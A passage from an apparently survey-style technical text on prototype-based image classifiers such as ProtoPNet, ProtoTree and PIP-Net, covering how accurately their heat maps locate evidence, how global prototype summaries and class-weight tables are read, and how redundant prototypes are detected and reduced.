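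In this case the heat map may well highlight the right place, such as the head, without showing that compression artefacts there raised the score. A hospital could run into the same problem if most of its scans of one disease came from a particular machine. The remedy sacrifices less accuracy here than it does for the crafted noise. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed training photographs at random, accuracy was 74.7% on the partly compressed test set and 76.3% on the original one. The scores also became steadier, though not completely steady.

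If the highlighted pixels produced the score, blacking them out should lower it. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* by blacking out up to 2% of each image in small steps, starting with the pixels that a heat map ranked highest. They compared the usual enlarged map with a random choice of pixels and with two methods that trace the score back through the network. The better of the two tracing methods, prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), passes the score backwards layer by layer and divides it among the inputs that contributed to it.

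The next table shows how much of the similarity score remained, averaged over all the deletions. Lower numbers mean the map highlighted pixels that mattered to the score.

| Model and image | Enlarged map | PRP | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, prototype's source photograph | 39% | 31% | 77% |
| ProtoPNet, test photograph | 71% | 61% | 93% |
| ProtoTree, prototype's source photograph | 98% | 78% | 99% |
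| ProtoTree, test photograph | 95% | 65% | 98% |

For ProtoTree, the enlarged map is hardly better than picking pixels at random. It does much better for ProtoPNet, probably because the researchers cropped those photographs around the bird, so a misplaced box is more likely to still overlap it. In one example from the supplement, Xu-Darme and colleagues found that deleting the pixels chosen by the enlarged map barely changed the score, while deleting the 0.3% of the image chosen by PRP cut it to about 15% of its original value.

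Although a latent patch can depend on the whole image, these results also show that most of the evidence is concentrated in a small area, which the usual box can miss. For prototypes of a ProtoPNet built on ResNet-50, blacking out less than 2% of the source photograph removed 80% of the score on average. For ProtoTree, the same reduction required blacking out about 7%.

A misplaced box can make a sound model look biased. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a picture as background if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird. By this standard, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes appeared to show background with the enlarged map, compared with 0.5% with PRP. For matched regions in test photographs, the share fell from 51.9% to 0.5%. The sky and the green leaf that appeared as tests in Nauta and colleagues' trees may therefore be partly artifacts of the drawing method.

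The 0.5% figure may be too reassuring, because a crop around scattered pixels can be large, and a large crop will usually include some of the bird. In one example from Xu-Darme and colleagues, the box shows tree branches, and the model was "also taking the bird into account", but it may still have used the branches.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, ran the opposite test. They drew a box around the strongest prototype's best match, using the top 10% of the enlarged map instead of the usual 5%. They then searched for changes to the photograph, only outside the box, that would lower the prototype's score. If the box contained all the evidence for that score, these changes could not affect it.

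In a standard ProtoPNet the score fell by 23.7% on average, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. After the change, an average of 13.5 more prototypes from other species scored higher than the one that had been strongest. Sacha and colleagues then trained corrected versions of four models and repeated the test:

| Model | Fall in score, standard | Accuracy before and after, standard | Fall in score, corrected | Accuracy before and after, corrected |
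|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4%, 68.2% | 1.7% | 76.5%, 74.0% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8%, 76.0% | 8.4% | 81.2%, 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5%, 70.4% | 1.7% | 82.9%, 78.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6%, 75.8% | 0.1% | 82.6%, 81.5% |

The correction has two parts. The first covers random rectangles in the training photographs with grey or noise. The second passes each photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region masked, and penalises differences between the two activation maps. This extra pass lengthens training by about 40%. For ProtoPNet, the first part alone reduces the fall in score to 5.0% and raises accuracy to 78.6%, so anyone training such a model has good reason to use at least that part.

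As in the work on abductive explanations, the search looks for something close to the worst case. Swapping one forest background for another would probably change the score by much less than 23.7%. Still, a viewer can't tell from an ordinary box that the background can affect the score at all.

### Making the region true by design

Carmichael and colleagues addressed the cause with a model called PixPNet. They wrote an algorithm that calculates the exact receptive field of every latent patch, and used it to draw the heat maps. They also cut off the underlying network at an earlier layer, so each latent patch depends on a smaller part of the photograph.

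To test the maps, the researchers started from an image of random noise and restored the photograph's pixels in the order that each map ranked them. In a version whose average receptive field is 9.7% of the image, the prototype's score returned to its original value after 13.0% of the pixels were restored in the new map's order, and after 84.1% in the enlarged map's order.

Smaller receptive fields reduce PixPNet's accuracy. With a receptive field covering 9.7% of the image, roughly a square of 70 by 70 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph, it classifies 75.3% of CUB photographs correctly. Accuracy rises to 79.8% at 52.5% of the image and 81.8% at 100%. Latent patches in the most accurate version depend on the entire photograph, although Carmichael and colleagues write that PixPNet localises parts without sacrificing accuracy. A user who wants a small box to contain every pixel that its patch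 depends on has to accept accuracy about six points lower.

PixPNet also replaces the class weights with a plain sum of the ten scores for each class. This should help with guarantees too, because it removes the thousands of small weights through which unlisted prototypes can help a rival class.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some recent models limit what a prototype can depend on. *ProtoMask* (2025) splits a photograph into several views using segmentation masks, which outline separate regions of an image. A prototype that matches one view can't depend on pixels in another. The model still needs a saliency method, which ranks pixels by importance, to draw the highlight, but a mistake by that method can only misplace the highlight within one region. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) draws each prototype's calculated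 receptive field instead of an enlarged map. This is safe, but in a very deep network the field could be the whole image, which would make the picture of little use.

Other papers keep the old assumption. *OPAL* (2026) takes each prototype's score from a single location and calls the image patch there the "exact evidence" behind the prototype's contribution. This is true of the latent patch, but it would be true of the pixels only if the receptive field were no larger than the image patch. *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026), which uses prototypes to predict brain activity, enlarges an 8 by 8 map and treats the bright areas as the regions that contributed most.

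Testing an explanation by its location can also mislead. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) checks whether the location most similar to a prototype falls inside the annotated box for the relevant part. This shows whether the similarity map peaks where a person would expect, but a peak over the beak doesn't prove that the beak's pixels caused it.

Small receptive fields don't guarantee that a model uses the right part either. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examines models that predict named features of a bird before predicting its species. In one, each location depends on a square only 33 pixels wide. The audit finds that a model can predict a feature accurately while relying on an unexpected part of the photograph, with a bias towards the head. Training on feature labels for individual photographs reduced this bias.

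*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) studies a problem in vision transformers where some image squares come to represent the whole image more than their own contents. Squares like these would make ProtoViT's outlines misleading, though the paper isn't about prototypes.

### Which error carries over to a global analysis

A misplaced highlight also affects a global analysis, because Chen and colleagues use enlarged activation maps to crop its pictures. PIP-Net's pictures, which *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) shows in a row of ten for each prototype, have the same weakness. If the crops are in the wrong place, an auditor may discard a good prototype because it seems to show twigs, or keep one that responds to something outside the crop. The ProtoTree prototypes that showed background with one drawing method but not with another are examples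 of this problem.

The problem of unlisted matches arises when someone presents a few of a model's prototypes as the reason for one prediction. A global analysis avoids this problem because it covers all the prototypes.

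## Summarising the whole set of prototypes

A global analysis of a ProtoPNet uses rows of pictures to show what each of the 2,000 prototypes responds to, and a table of class weights to show how each response affects the class totals.

### Building a row of best matches

The program that Chen and colleagues wrote for global analysis needs only a saved model and the dataset, with no photograph to explain. The procedure is:

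1. Pass every training photograph through the network, and record each prototype's similarity score and the location of its best match.
2. For each prototype, sort the photographs by score and keep the few at the top, often ten.
3. Crop the best-matching region from each of them, by the same rule that crops a prototype's source patch.
4. Put the crops in a row, from the strongest match to the weakest.
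5. Repeat these steps with the test photographs.

CUB contains 11,788 photographs, so a full scan takes about 1.2 billion comparisons between prototypes and latent patches. A computer can do this easily, but a person who spends ten seconds on each row needs about five and a half hours to look through the 2,000 training rows once.

The first picture in a row of training matches provides no evidence, because projection has made the prototype identical to a latent patch from a training photograph, and that patch is always the best match. Moffett and colleagues point this out in *Appendix for Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, where they print 15 prototypes with the ten best matches for each. A training row of ten therefore contains nine new pictures, compared with ten in a test row.

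### How to read a row

Chen and colleagues print one row in which every crop shows the head of a black-footed albatross, and another in which every crop shows the yellow stripe on the wing of a golden-winged warbler. Each row shows one part of one species, so a reader can be fairly confident about what the prototype represents. The warbler row is more specific because it shows a single marking, while the albatross row leaves open whether the prototype responds to the bill, the dark plumage or the shape of the head. Differences within a row can help to narrow this down. For example, if some of the heads face left and others face right, the direction can't matter much.

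A third row clearly shows feet, but Chen and colleagues describe them only as belonging to "some gull". If several gull species have similar feet, this prototype could add points for the wrong species.

Chen and colleagues report that the crops in a row generally show the same thing and mostly come from the prototype's own species. They found that a row of mixed species usually means the prototype shows background, and their code uses this rule to remove such prototypes automatically. The rule suits models like ProtoPNet, where each prototype belongs to one species. In ProtoPool and PIP-Net, species share prototypes, so a mixed row may show a feature that several species have in common, and the reader has to judge by the pictures alone.

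### The table of class weights

A row leaves out the class weights, which show whether the model uses the prototype as evidence for a species, against it, or not at all. A ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes and 200 species has a table of 400,000 class weights, which is readable only if nearly all of them are zero.

Training is meant to produce a table with 2,000 weights near 1, which link each prototype to its own species, and 398,000 weights near zero. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) trained new ProtoPNets on CUB and counted any weight between −0.001 and 0.001 as zero. By that rule, 99.3% of the weights were zero. That left about 2,800 weights, 800 more than intended, and about one in five of them was negative. The researchers had to start the weights for other species at zero to get this result, because the table did not become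 sparse when they started them at −0.5, as in the original method.

Even a clean ProtoPNet table contains little information, because ProtoPNet gives every species ten prototypes, which fixes most of the table in advance. The weights also barely vary, as the woodpecker score sheets showed.

PIP-Net's table is more informative because the model learns which prototypes matter to which species. The version built on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, starts with 768 candidate prototypes. Nauta and colleagues find that after training on CUB, 495 of them have at least one non-zero weight, and 99.3% of all the weights are zero. That leaves roughly 1,100 non-zero weights, or five to six per species, so a person can look up a species and see all its evidence at once. Each of the 495 prototypes counts towards about two species on average.

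Sparsity on bird photographs doesn't guarantee sparsity elsewhere. Schlinge and colleagues also trained models on Animals with Attributes 2, a collection of animal photographs, to predict which of 49 visible attributes each animal has. Only 18% of ProtoPNet's weights were zero on this task, and nearly as many were negative as positive. Its table had almost 20,000 non-zero entries, far too many to read. In PIP-Net's table, 98.7% of the entries were still zero.

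### Counting which prototypes the model uses

A large weight has no effect if the prototype never matches anything, so a summary can also count how often each prototype contributes. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks*, by Narayanan and Bergen, combines these counts with the weight table and tests the combination on artificial images that follow a known rule.

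Each image has three channels, which are separate layers like the red, green and blue of a colour photograph. The first channel contains a random handwritten digit unrelated to the label. The second contains an even digit and the third an odd one, both on the same side of the image. The label is the even digit if they are on the right and the odd digit if they are on the left. The model has 50 prototypes for each channel and must learn this rule from labelled examples.

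The weight table matches the rule. For even labels, prototypes from the second channel have large weights and those from the third have weights near zero. For odd labels it is the other way round, and most prototypes from the irrelevant first channel have weights near zero.

For each label, Narayanan and Bergen then find the prototype that most often contributes the most points. For eight of the ten labels, this prototype shows the correct digit. For the label 5, it shows an empty area, which is a legitimate clue because the right side of the second and third channels is always blank when the label is odd. For the label 8, it shows a 2, perhaps because the model confuses the two shapes. Neither exception would have been visible from the weights alone. But the counts include only correctly classified images, so they could miss a prototype that mostly causes mistakes.

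### Drawing a ProtoTree whole

A ProtoTree needs no table of class weights, because the tree shows how the prototypes lead to each species. Nauta and colleagues begin with 511 forks for CUB and, after training, cut away the branches whose leaves don't favour any species. About 202 forks remain, with almost no change in accuracy. A binary tree with 202 forks has 203 leaves, roughly one per species. A person can print the whole model as one large diagram.

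The diagram also shows how species relate to each other. Birds with white chests, for example, end up close together. To see how the model tells two species apart, a reader can find the fork where their paths separate. With a ProtoPNet, the reader would have to compare at least 20 prototypes and their weights.

The picture at a deep fork may show a bird that would have branched off much earlier, because ProtoTree's projection step searches all the training photographs, whatever their species or path through the tree. A row of best matches can also include such birds, unless the program searches only the photographs that reach the fork.

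Combining trees makes the summary longer. Nauta and colleagues raise accuracy from 82.2% to 87.2% by averaging five trees, but a reader then has five diagrams and 1,008 prototypes to inspect.

### How many prototypes a person has to inspect

In the PIP-Net paper, Nauta and colleagues compare models by global size, the number of prototypes in the whole model, and local size, the number in one explanation. These are the figures for CUB:

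| Model | Accuracy | Global size | Local size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5% | 202 | 202 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 202 | 8.3 |
| PIP-Net (ConvNeXt) | 84.3% | 495 | 10 (4 for the predicted class) |

For PIP-Net, the global size counts prototypes with at least one non-zero class weight. The local size counts those that also have a presence score above 0.1 in the photograph. ProtoTree's local size of 8.3 applies only when the tree uses a single path to make its prediction.

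ProtoPNet's local size is 2,000 because the model scores all 2,000 prototypes, although published explanations show ten or fewer of them. The table makes the contrast with PIP-Net look larger than it is, since the fair comparison for the predicted species alone is ten prototypes against four.

*Tell me why* (2025) uses the same two sizes and proposes adding to every score sheet the share of the total that the displayed prototypes account for. For the red-bellied woodpecker, the three printed matches account for 52%. This would be an easy improvement, since readers could see how much was omitted without having to inspect it.

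The sizes also depend on the counting rule. Schlinge and colleagues count a prototype towards the local size if its score is more than a tenth of the highest score in the same image. They trained all the models in the same way, with ResNet-50 as the underlying network and a 7 by 7 grid:

| Model | Birds (CUB) | Cars | Animal attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1,348 of 2,000 | 1,198 of 1,960 | 184 of 490 |
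| ProtoPool | 168 of 205 | 170 of 201 | 88 of 168 |
| PIP-Net | 68 of 858 | 69 of 514 | 70 of 206 |

PIP-Net still has the smallest explanations in this table, but its 68 prototypes are many more than the 12 that Nauta and colleagues report for their ResNet-50 version. Part of the difference may come from the grid, which has 28 by 28 cells in the original. The new formula also counts prototypes that have no weight for any class and so cannot affect the prediction.

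The order of the models changes on NICO, which Schlinge and colleagues use to train models to recognise ten kinds of animals. There, ProtoPool's explanations contain about 3 prototypes, ProtoPNet's 16 and PIP-Net's 71, although the other two models have only 50 prototypes in total. The size of PIP-Net's explanations hardly changes between the four datasets, which suggests that it depends more on the design of the network than on the task.

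ProtoPNet's global size is an upper limit on its number of different prototypes, because projection can move several prototypes onto the same latent patch. Moffett and colleagues counted the different prototypes left in their most accurate models. On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNets with the original similarity formula kept 48% to 76% of their starting prototypes, depending on the underlying network, or roughly 1,000 to 1,500 out of 2,000. Models that used cosine similarity kept only 28% to 36%. Published sizes that repeat the starting number therefore overstate how many prototypes there are to inspect.

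### What each analysis leaves out

**Duplicates in a single explanation.** Suppose three prototypes of one species all represent the same wing stripe, and each scores 4 with a weight of 1. Together they add 12 points, most of which could disappear at once if a twig covered the stripe. A viewer who sees three matches on the score sheet will probably take them for three separate reasons. An attentive viewer may notice the repeated picture when prototypes share exactly the same source patch, but near-duplicates can come from different photographs. Comparing the prototypes' rows of best matches reveals these near-duplicates. Nauta and colleagues print two such rows from a ProtoPNet that appear to be duplicates. Duplication can also be measured across a whole model.

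A person who checks a model by reading explanations of individual predictions sees only the prototypes that appear in them. If a prototype appears in one explanation in a thousand, someone who reads 100 random explanations has about a 90% chance of missing it. That prototype might respond to a photographer's watermark and cause a small but steady number of errors. A global analysis lists every prototype, including rare ones. The list doesn't show how often the model uses each one, so an auditor with limited time also needs usage counts.

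A table of class weights can't explain a particular prediction, because it is the same for every photograph. A species may have ten prototypes with weights near 1, but if one of them scores 6.5 on a photograph and another scores 0.5, the first contributes about thirteen times as many points. Usage counts can't explain a particular prediction either, because the prototype that most often supports a species may match a part that is hidden in that photograph. Someone who wants to contest one decision needs the score sheet for that case.

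### Which images go into the summary

A row of training photographs shows what the model learned the prototype from, including any biases in the data. Close matches in this row are unsurprising, because training pulled these photographs towards the prototypes. A row of test photographs shows whether the prototype still matches the same feature in photographs that had no influence on it.

The difference between training and test photographs tends to be small when both come from the same collection. Nauta and colleagues measured purity, the share of a prototype's ten best patches that show the same body part. Average purity for ProtoPNet was 0.44 on training photographs and 0.46 on test photographs, and for PIP-Net it was 0.92 and 0.93.

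A good prototype can look bad if its class is rare. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, enough to fill a row of ten. If a species had only six, at least four pictures in the row would come from other species, even if the prototype matched its own species perfectly. An auditor could easily mistake the prototype for a background prototype. Shorter rows for rare classes would help, as would printing the number of available photographs beside each row. Rare classes can also disappear from usage counts that cover a whole dataset, which is a good reason to count each class separately, as Narayanan and Bergen do.

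Images from a different setting can reveal problems that training images and ordinary test images do not. Schlinge and colleagues divided the NICO photographs by colour so that the test animals would tend to appear against different backgrounds from the training animals. Their models still classified about 90% of the test photographs correctly, but the region that matched a prototype in a test photograph was often much larger than the one in the nearest training photograph. A summary based only on training photographs would show only compact, convincing patches. An auditor should include images from where people will use the model, even if they are unlabelled.

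### Why the best matches can flatter a prototype

The ten pictures that fit the prototype best are less than 0.2% of the training photographs in CUB, and the model uses the prototype's score on all the others too. A prototype could have ten perfect albatross heads at the top of its ranking and a mixture of necks, wings and branches further down, and those weaker matches would still add points.

Schlinge and colleagues checked which body parts each prototype highlighted across the whole CUB test set. They conclude that a prototype typically corresponds to several concepts, even if it seems coherent in a single photograph. PIP-Net's consistency was notably lower than the purity Nauta and colleagues had reported from the ten best patches. The larger sample can't explain the whole difference, because Schlinge and colleagues also used a different formula, a coarser grid and another method of highlighting.

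Nauta and colleagues went beyond the top ten on PartImageNet, a collection of everyday images with labelled parts. They included every patch where a prototype's presence score was above 0.5, and average purity was still 92%. The test was more lenient than the one on birds because a patch only had to overlap the right part, not contain its centre. Still, the result suggests that some prototypes keep their meaning beyond their best matches. An auditor can check this for any prototype by adding a few random pictures from the middle of its ranking to the row.

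## Detecting redundant prototypes

A ProtoPNet can store the same feature of a species in many prototypes. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows a model in which six of a species' ten prototypes match nearly identical wing patterns. In its American goldfinch example, five of the ten prototypes show background and at least two show the wing, which leaves few for the rest of the bird.

### Why training produces duplicates

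ProtoPNet gives every species ten prototypes, whether or not the species has ten distinctive features, and the cluster cost depends only on the nearest one. If the other nine were all copies of it, the cluster cost would be the same.

The cross-entropy term encourages prototypes to duplicate each other. Early in training, each of the ten scores counts towards the species' total with a weight of 1. If the wing stripe separates the species from its relatives better than any other feature, a second prototype on the stripe will usually improve the prediction more than one on the feet. The same incentive applies to all ten prototypes, and no term in the loss reduces the benefit of repeating a feature.

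In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to neural collapse, a tendency of classifiers late in training to give all the images of a class nearly the same feature vector. If every latent patch of a species converged to one point, its ten prototypes would end up there too. Real ProtoPNets don't collapse completely. Identical patches would give a photograph a flat activation map, and the published maps have clear peaks. But the argument suggests that longer training could make duplication worse.

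### Comparing vectors and comparing responses

Exact duplicates are easy to find because they have the same source patch after projection, so Moffett and colleagues could count the distinct patches. For near-duplicates, the obvious test is to measure the distance between every pair of prototype vectors. A model with 2,000 prototypes has 1,999,000 pairs, which a computer can easily check.

Two prototypes with almost the same vector will give almost the same score to nearly any photograph. But prototypes can also behave alike when their vectors are far apart. The separation cost pushes each prototype away from the patches of other species, so two species with the same pale belly can end up with distant belly prototypes. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020), in *ProtoPShare*, found distant pairs of this kind for bright bellies with greyish wings and for car fenders. They therefore compare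 how two prototypes p and q respond to the training images:

similarity(p, q) = 1 / Σ (s_p(x) − s_q(x))²

Here s_p(x) is the similarity score of prototype p for image x, and the sum runs over all training images. The closer the two sets of scores, the higher the result.

In this invented example, prototypes A and B show the pale bellies of two species, and the squared distance between their vectors is 4. Prototype C shows a pale twig, and its squared distance from A is only 0.25.

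| Photograph | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | (A − B)² | (A − C)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale-bellied bird | 3.0 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 2.25 |
| Pale-bellied bird on a pale twig | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Dark bird on a branch | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| **Sum** | | | | **0.06** | **3.50** |
| **Similarity (1 / sum)** | | | | **16.7** | **0.29** |

C looks like the duplicate of A if we compare the vectors, but B is the duplicate if we compare the responses, where its similarity to A is almost 60 times that of C.

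People tend to agree with the second test. Rymarczyk and colleagues showed 57 people the closest pairs of prototypes by each measure and asked which pair had the more consistent meaning. Of the 285 answers, 195 favoured the pair with similar responses, 61 favoured the pair with similar vectors, and 29 were undecided.

The response test also has a weakness, because it ignores where in the photograph each prototype matches. In the example, the vectors of A and B are too far apart for any single latent patch to score about 3 on both, so the two prototypes must match different cells of the grid. Those cells could show two parts of the same belly or a head and a tail. If a species' head and tail are both visible in most of its photographs, the scores of their prototypes can rise and fall together, making the prototypes look redundant even though they are separate pieces of evidence. Anyone using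 this test should also check where the prototypes match.

### Merging similar prototypes

ProtoPShare starts with a trained ProtoPNet and reduces the number of prototypes step by step:

1. Calculate the response similarity of every pair of prototypes.
2. Select the most similar pairs, enough to merge about 5% of the prototypes.
3. In each pair, delete one prototype and add its class weights to those of the other.
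4. Retrain the class weights for 25 iterations, then return to step 1.

If the leg prototypes of a common yellowthroat and a prothonotary warbler respond alike, one is removed and the other adds points to both species' scores. Shared prototypes also show which classes resemble each other. In a model trained on cars, the Audi S5 coupe shares four prototypes with the Audi S5 convertible and none with the Acura RL sedan.

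Merging keeps some useful prototypes that ProtoPNet's own clean-up would delete. The clean-up treats a prototype as background if its best matches come from several species. Rymarczyk and colleagues examined the deleted prototypes and found that about 30% showed real parts that other species also have.

When two merged prototypes belong to the same species, adding their class weights can count the same feature twice. In one case, ProtoPShare merged eighteen prototypes from seventeen species into a single pale-belly prototype, so at least one species must have contributed two. If each had a weight of 1, the merged prototype starts with a weight of 2 for that species, so the explanation is a row shorter but the belly still counts double unless retraining lowers the weight.

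The next table compares the accuracy on CUB of a model whose prototypes were merged and a ProtoPNet that had the smaller number of prototypes from the start.

| Underlying network | Prototypes | Merged from 2,000 | ProtoPNet of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 400 | 74.7% | 72.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 1,000 | 73.6% | 71.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 | 74.7% | 46.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 600 | 76.5% | 70.8% |

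Training many prototypes and merging them works better than training few. Merging probably lowers accuracy by a few percentage points compared with the full-size models of Chen and colleagues. In Lin and Wright's own comparison on DenseNet-161, ProtoPNet scored 76.1% and ProtoPShare 74.4%.

These figures are weaker evidence of redundancy than they seem. Rymarczyk and colleagues also merged prototypes at random, and accuracy held up surprisingly well even with half of them gone. Retraining the class weights can evidently compensate for many bad merges, so steady accuracy doesn't prove that the merged prototypes had the same meaning. As merging continued, accuracy eventually fell sharply in every model, so anyone merging prototypes should keep testing on held-out images.

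Rymarczyk and colleagues also prove that merging leaves a prediction unchanged if the winning class has a large enough lead. But the proof assumes that the merged vectors lie close together, so it doesn't cover the distant pairs that the response test was designed to find.

### Designs that try to prevent duplicates

In ProtoPool (2022), Rymarczyk and several of the same colleagues let species share a pool of prototypes from the beginning. Each species has a fixed number of slots, and each slot starts as a set of probabilities over the whole pool. Random noise in the early stages varies which prototype a slot uses, and as the noise fades, the slot becomes tied to one. A penalty discourages assigning the same prototype to two slots of the same species. The penalty applies to the assignments, not the prototypes themselves, so two slots can still end up with near-copies.

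ProtoPool also changes the similarity score by subtracting the activation map's average from its maximum, so a prototype that matches everywhere scores low. This should favour prototypes that match one small region, but two prototypes can still match the same region.

TesNet (2021) adds a penalty that pushes the prototypes of each class towards being orthogonal (at right angles to each other). Jia and colleagues argue that a penalty can't guarantee orthogonality, because the classification loss may outweigh it. Their model keeps each class's prototypes exactly orthogonal throughout training, so they can't collapse into one.

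Even prototype vectors at exact right angles to each other can match the same part of an image. In Jia and colleagues' model, the class score depends mainly on the space that the vectors span together. The vectors can therefore rotate within that space with little effect on the score, even though this changes what each one matches. To address this, the researchers add a second penalty for prototypes whose heat maps overlap. Among medical models, *MedFormer-UR* (2026) penalises similar vectors, while *LPD* (2025), which outlines tissue types in microscope images, penalises prototypes of the same class that respond in the same regions.

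**Grouping parts into concepts.** *Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) presents PCMNet, which checks for duplicates after finding the parts. The network first divides each image into a few regions, such as head or wing, without part labels. At each location, the weights for the parts and the background sum to 1, so two parts can't both have full weight there. A loss term keeps the vectors of different parts at least 1.5 apart.

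PCMNet then collects the vectors for one part of a species, such as its wings, and groups similar ones with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of groups in advance. The centre of each group becomes a concept. A species may need only one wing concept if its wings are uniform, or several if they vary.

PCMNet has 2,954 concepts for the 200 bird species, almost 15 per species and more than ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes. Because it groups the vectors of each species separately, it can't merge concepts that represent the same wing pattern in two species.

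*Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) removes the original cause of duplication. Its method first discards the background patches. It then assigns each remaining patch of a species to exactly one of that species' prototypes, and gives each prototype roughly the same number of patches. Every prototype is a running average of its own patches. Training therefore no longer depends on the nearest prototype alone, because the others must also represent their share of the bird. Without the two assignment rules, accuracy before fine-tuning the network was only 9%.

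The equal shares are somewhat arbitrary because a wing fills far more of a photograph than an eye does. A large part may get two prototypes, and several small parts may have to share one.

### Overlap in ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net

Schlinge and colleagues' QuanProto library has 22 metrics for prototype models. One group measures contrast, meaning how much the prototypes differ. The others measure the size of the explanations, whether the highlight covers the relevant pixels, how well prototypes line up with object parts, and whether they withstand small changes to the image. To test the last of these, the researchers slightly altered the colours and added noise, blur and compression. The scores of the top prototypes changed by 16.9% in ProtoPNet, 49.3% in ProtoPool and 0.5% in PIP-Net.

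To measure contrast, they compare the five prototypes that score highest on each test photograph. These are the results for CUB:

| Metric | What it measures | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC | Distance between best matches, in grid cells | 1.95 | 0.71 | 3.99 |
| PALC | Share of two prototypes' combined region that they don't have in common | 39.8% | 15.6% | 100% |
| APD, same species | Cosine distance between prototype vectors | 0.00 | 0.00 | |
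| APD, different species | As above | 0.01 | 0.00 | |
| AFD, same species | Cosine distance between the matched latent patches | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| AFD, different species | As above | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Entropy | Spread of a prototype's scores over all test photographs | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.34 |

PIP-Net has no entries for APD because it doesn't store prototype vectors. Higher values mean more contrast in every row except entropy, where a low value means that a prototype's scores fall in a narrow range across photographs.

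Two cells picked at random from a 7 by 7 grid are about 4.6 steps apart, counting horizontally and vertically. Compared with that, PIP-Net's matches are spread across the photograph, ProtoPNet's are bunched together, and ProtoPool's are mostly in the same cell or the next one. Deleting ProtoPNet's supposed background prototypes barely changes its average distance, which falls from 1.95 to 1.92.

The distances near zero show that a vector test can be misleading. A test based on angles would count almost all of ProtoPNet's prototypes as duplicates, including those of different species. But the model tells most of the 200 species apart, so the small differences between the vectors must carry information. The vectors tend to point in similar directions because every entry in ProtoPNet's latent patches is between 0 and 1, and the model computes its scores from squared distance, not angles.

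PIP-Net gets perfect marks largely because its softmax makes the prototypes compete for each cell, so two of them can hardly respond strongly to the same one. Duplicates are still possible. One prototype could respond to red heads in bright light and another to red heads in shade. They would never overlap, and their scores would differ from photograph to photograph, so both the location metrics and ProtoPShare's formula would fail to detect them. Only someone comparing their rows of best matches would notice the duplication.

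Overlap also depends on the task. When the models predict animal attributes, the best matches of ProtoPNet's top five prototypes are 3.86 cells apart, twice the distance for birds. An animal has many attributes, so the strongest prototypes are more likely to represent different things.

### Distinct regions and coverage of the object

Zhu and colleagues propose two scores. The first, distinctiveness, needs only the activation maps, and the second also needs an outline of the object. To compute distinctiveness, they draw a fixed-size box around the region of each photograph that best matches each prototype of the correct species. For each pair of boxes, they divide the area of overlap by the total area the two boxes cover. They then average this ratio over all pairs and photographs and subtract the result from 1. The score is 0% if all the boxes coincide and 100% if none overlap.

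To measure comprehensiveness, they combine the strongly activated regions of all the species' prototypes and compare the result with the outline of the bird. They again divide the shared area by the combined area, so missing the legs or highlighting the sky lowers a model's score.

The table gives distinctiveness on CUB for models built on DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from unlabelled images.

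| Model | Three prototypes per species | Five prototypes per species | Accuracy with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 5.8% | 12.0% | 88.2% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 5.9% | 10.3% | 88.1% |
| ProtoPool | 87.6% | 89.6% | 89.9% |
| TesNet | 41.2% | 81.9% | 90.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | 86.4% | 94.5% | 90.8% |

In the ProtoPNet with five prototypes, the boxes overlap by 88% on average, so all five are in nearly the same place. TesNet's boxes overlap much less, but its score with three prototypes shows that pushing prototypes towards right angles to each other doesn't reliably separate their matches.

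ProtoPool does well here but worst of all in Schlinge and colleagues' comparison. The two studies use different underlying networks, and one compares prototypes of the correct species while the other compares the five strongest from any species. Whether ProtoPool produces duplicates therefore seems to depend on how it is built and tested, and neither result is enough to tell whether a new model will have them.

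A high distinctiveness score is easy to get. Boxes scattered at random over a photograph would score close to 90% or higher, and some of ProtoPool's prototypes highlight background. The second score, comprehensiveness, is therefore important too. ProtoPNet scores very low on it, TesNet does best among the older models, and Zhu and colleagues' model does better still. Both scores assume that an enlarged activation map marks the right part of the image, which is often doubtful.

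Lin and Wright use the part locations in CUB to measure similar properties. They count a prototype as matching a part if its highlighted region covers more than 20% of that part. Their coverage score combines the share of prototypes that match at least one part with the share of parts matched by at least one prototype. Their diversity score falls when prototypes on the same part highlight the same pixels, and when most prototypes are concentrated on a few parts.

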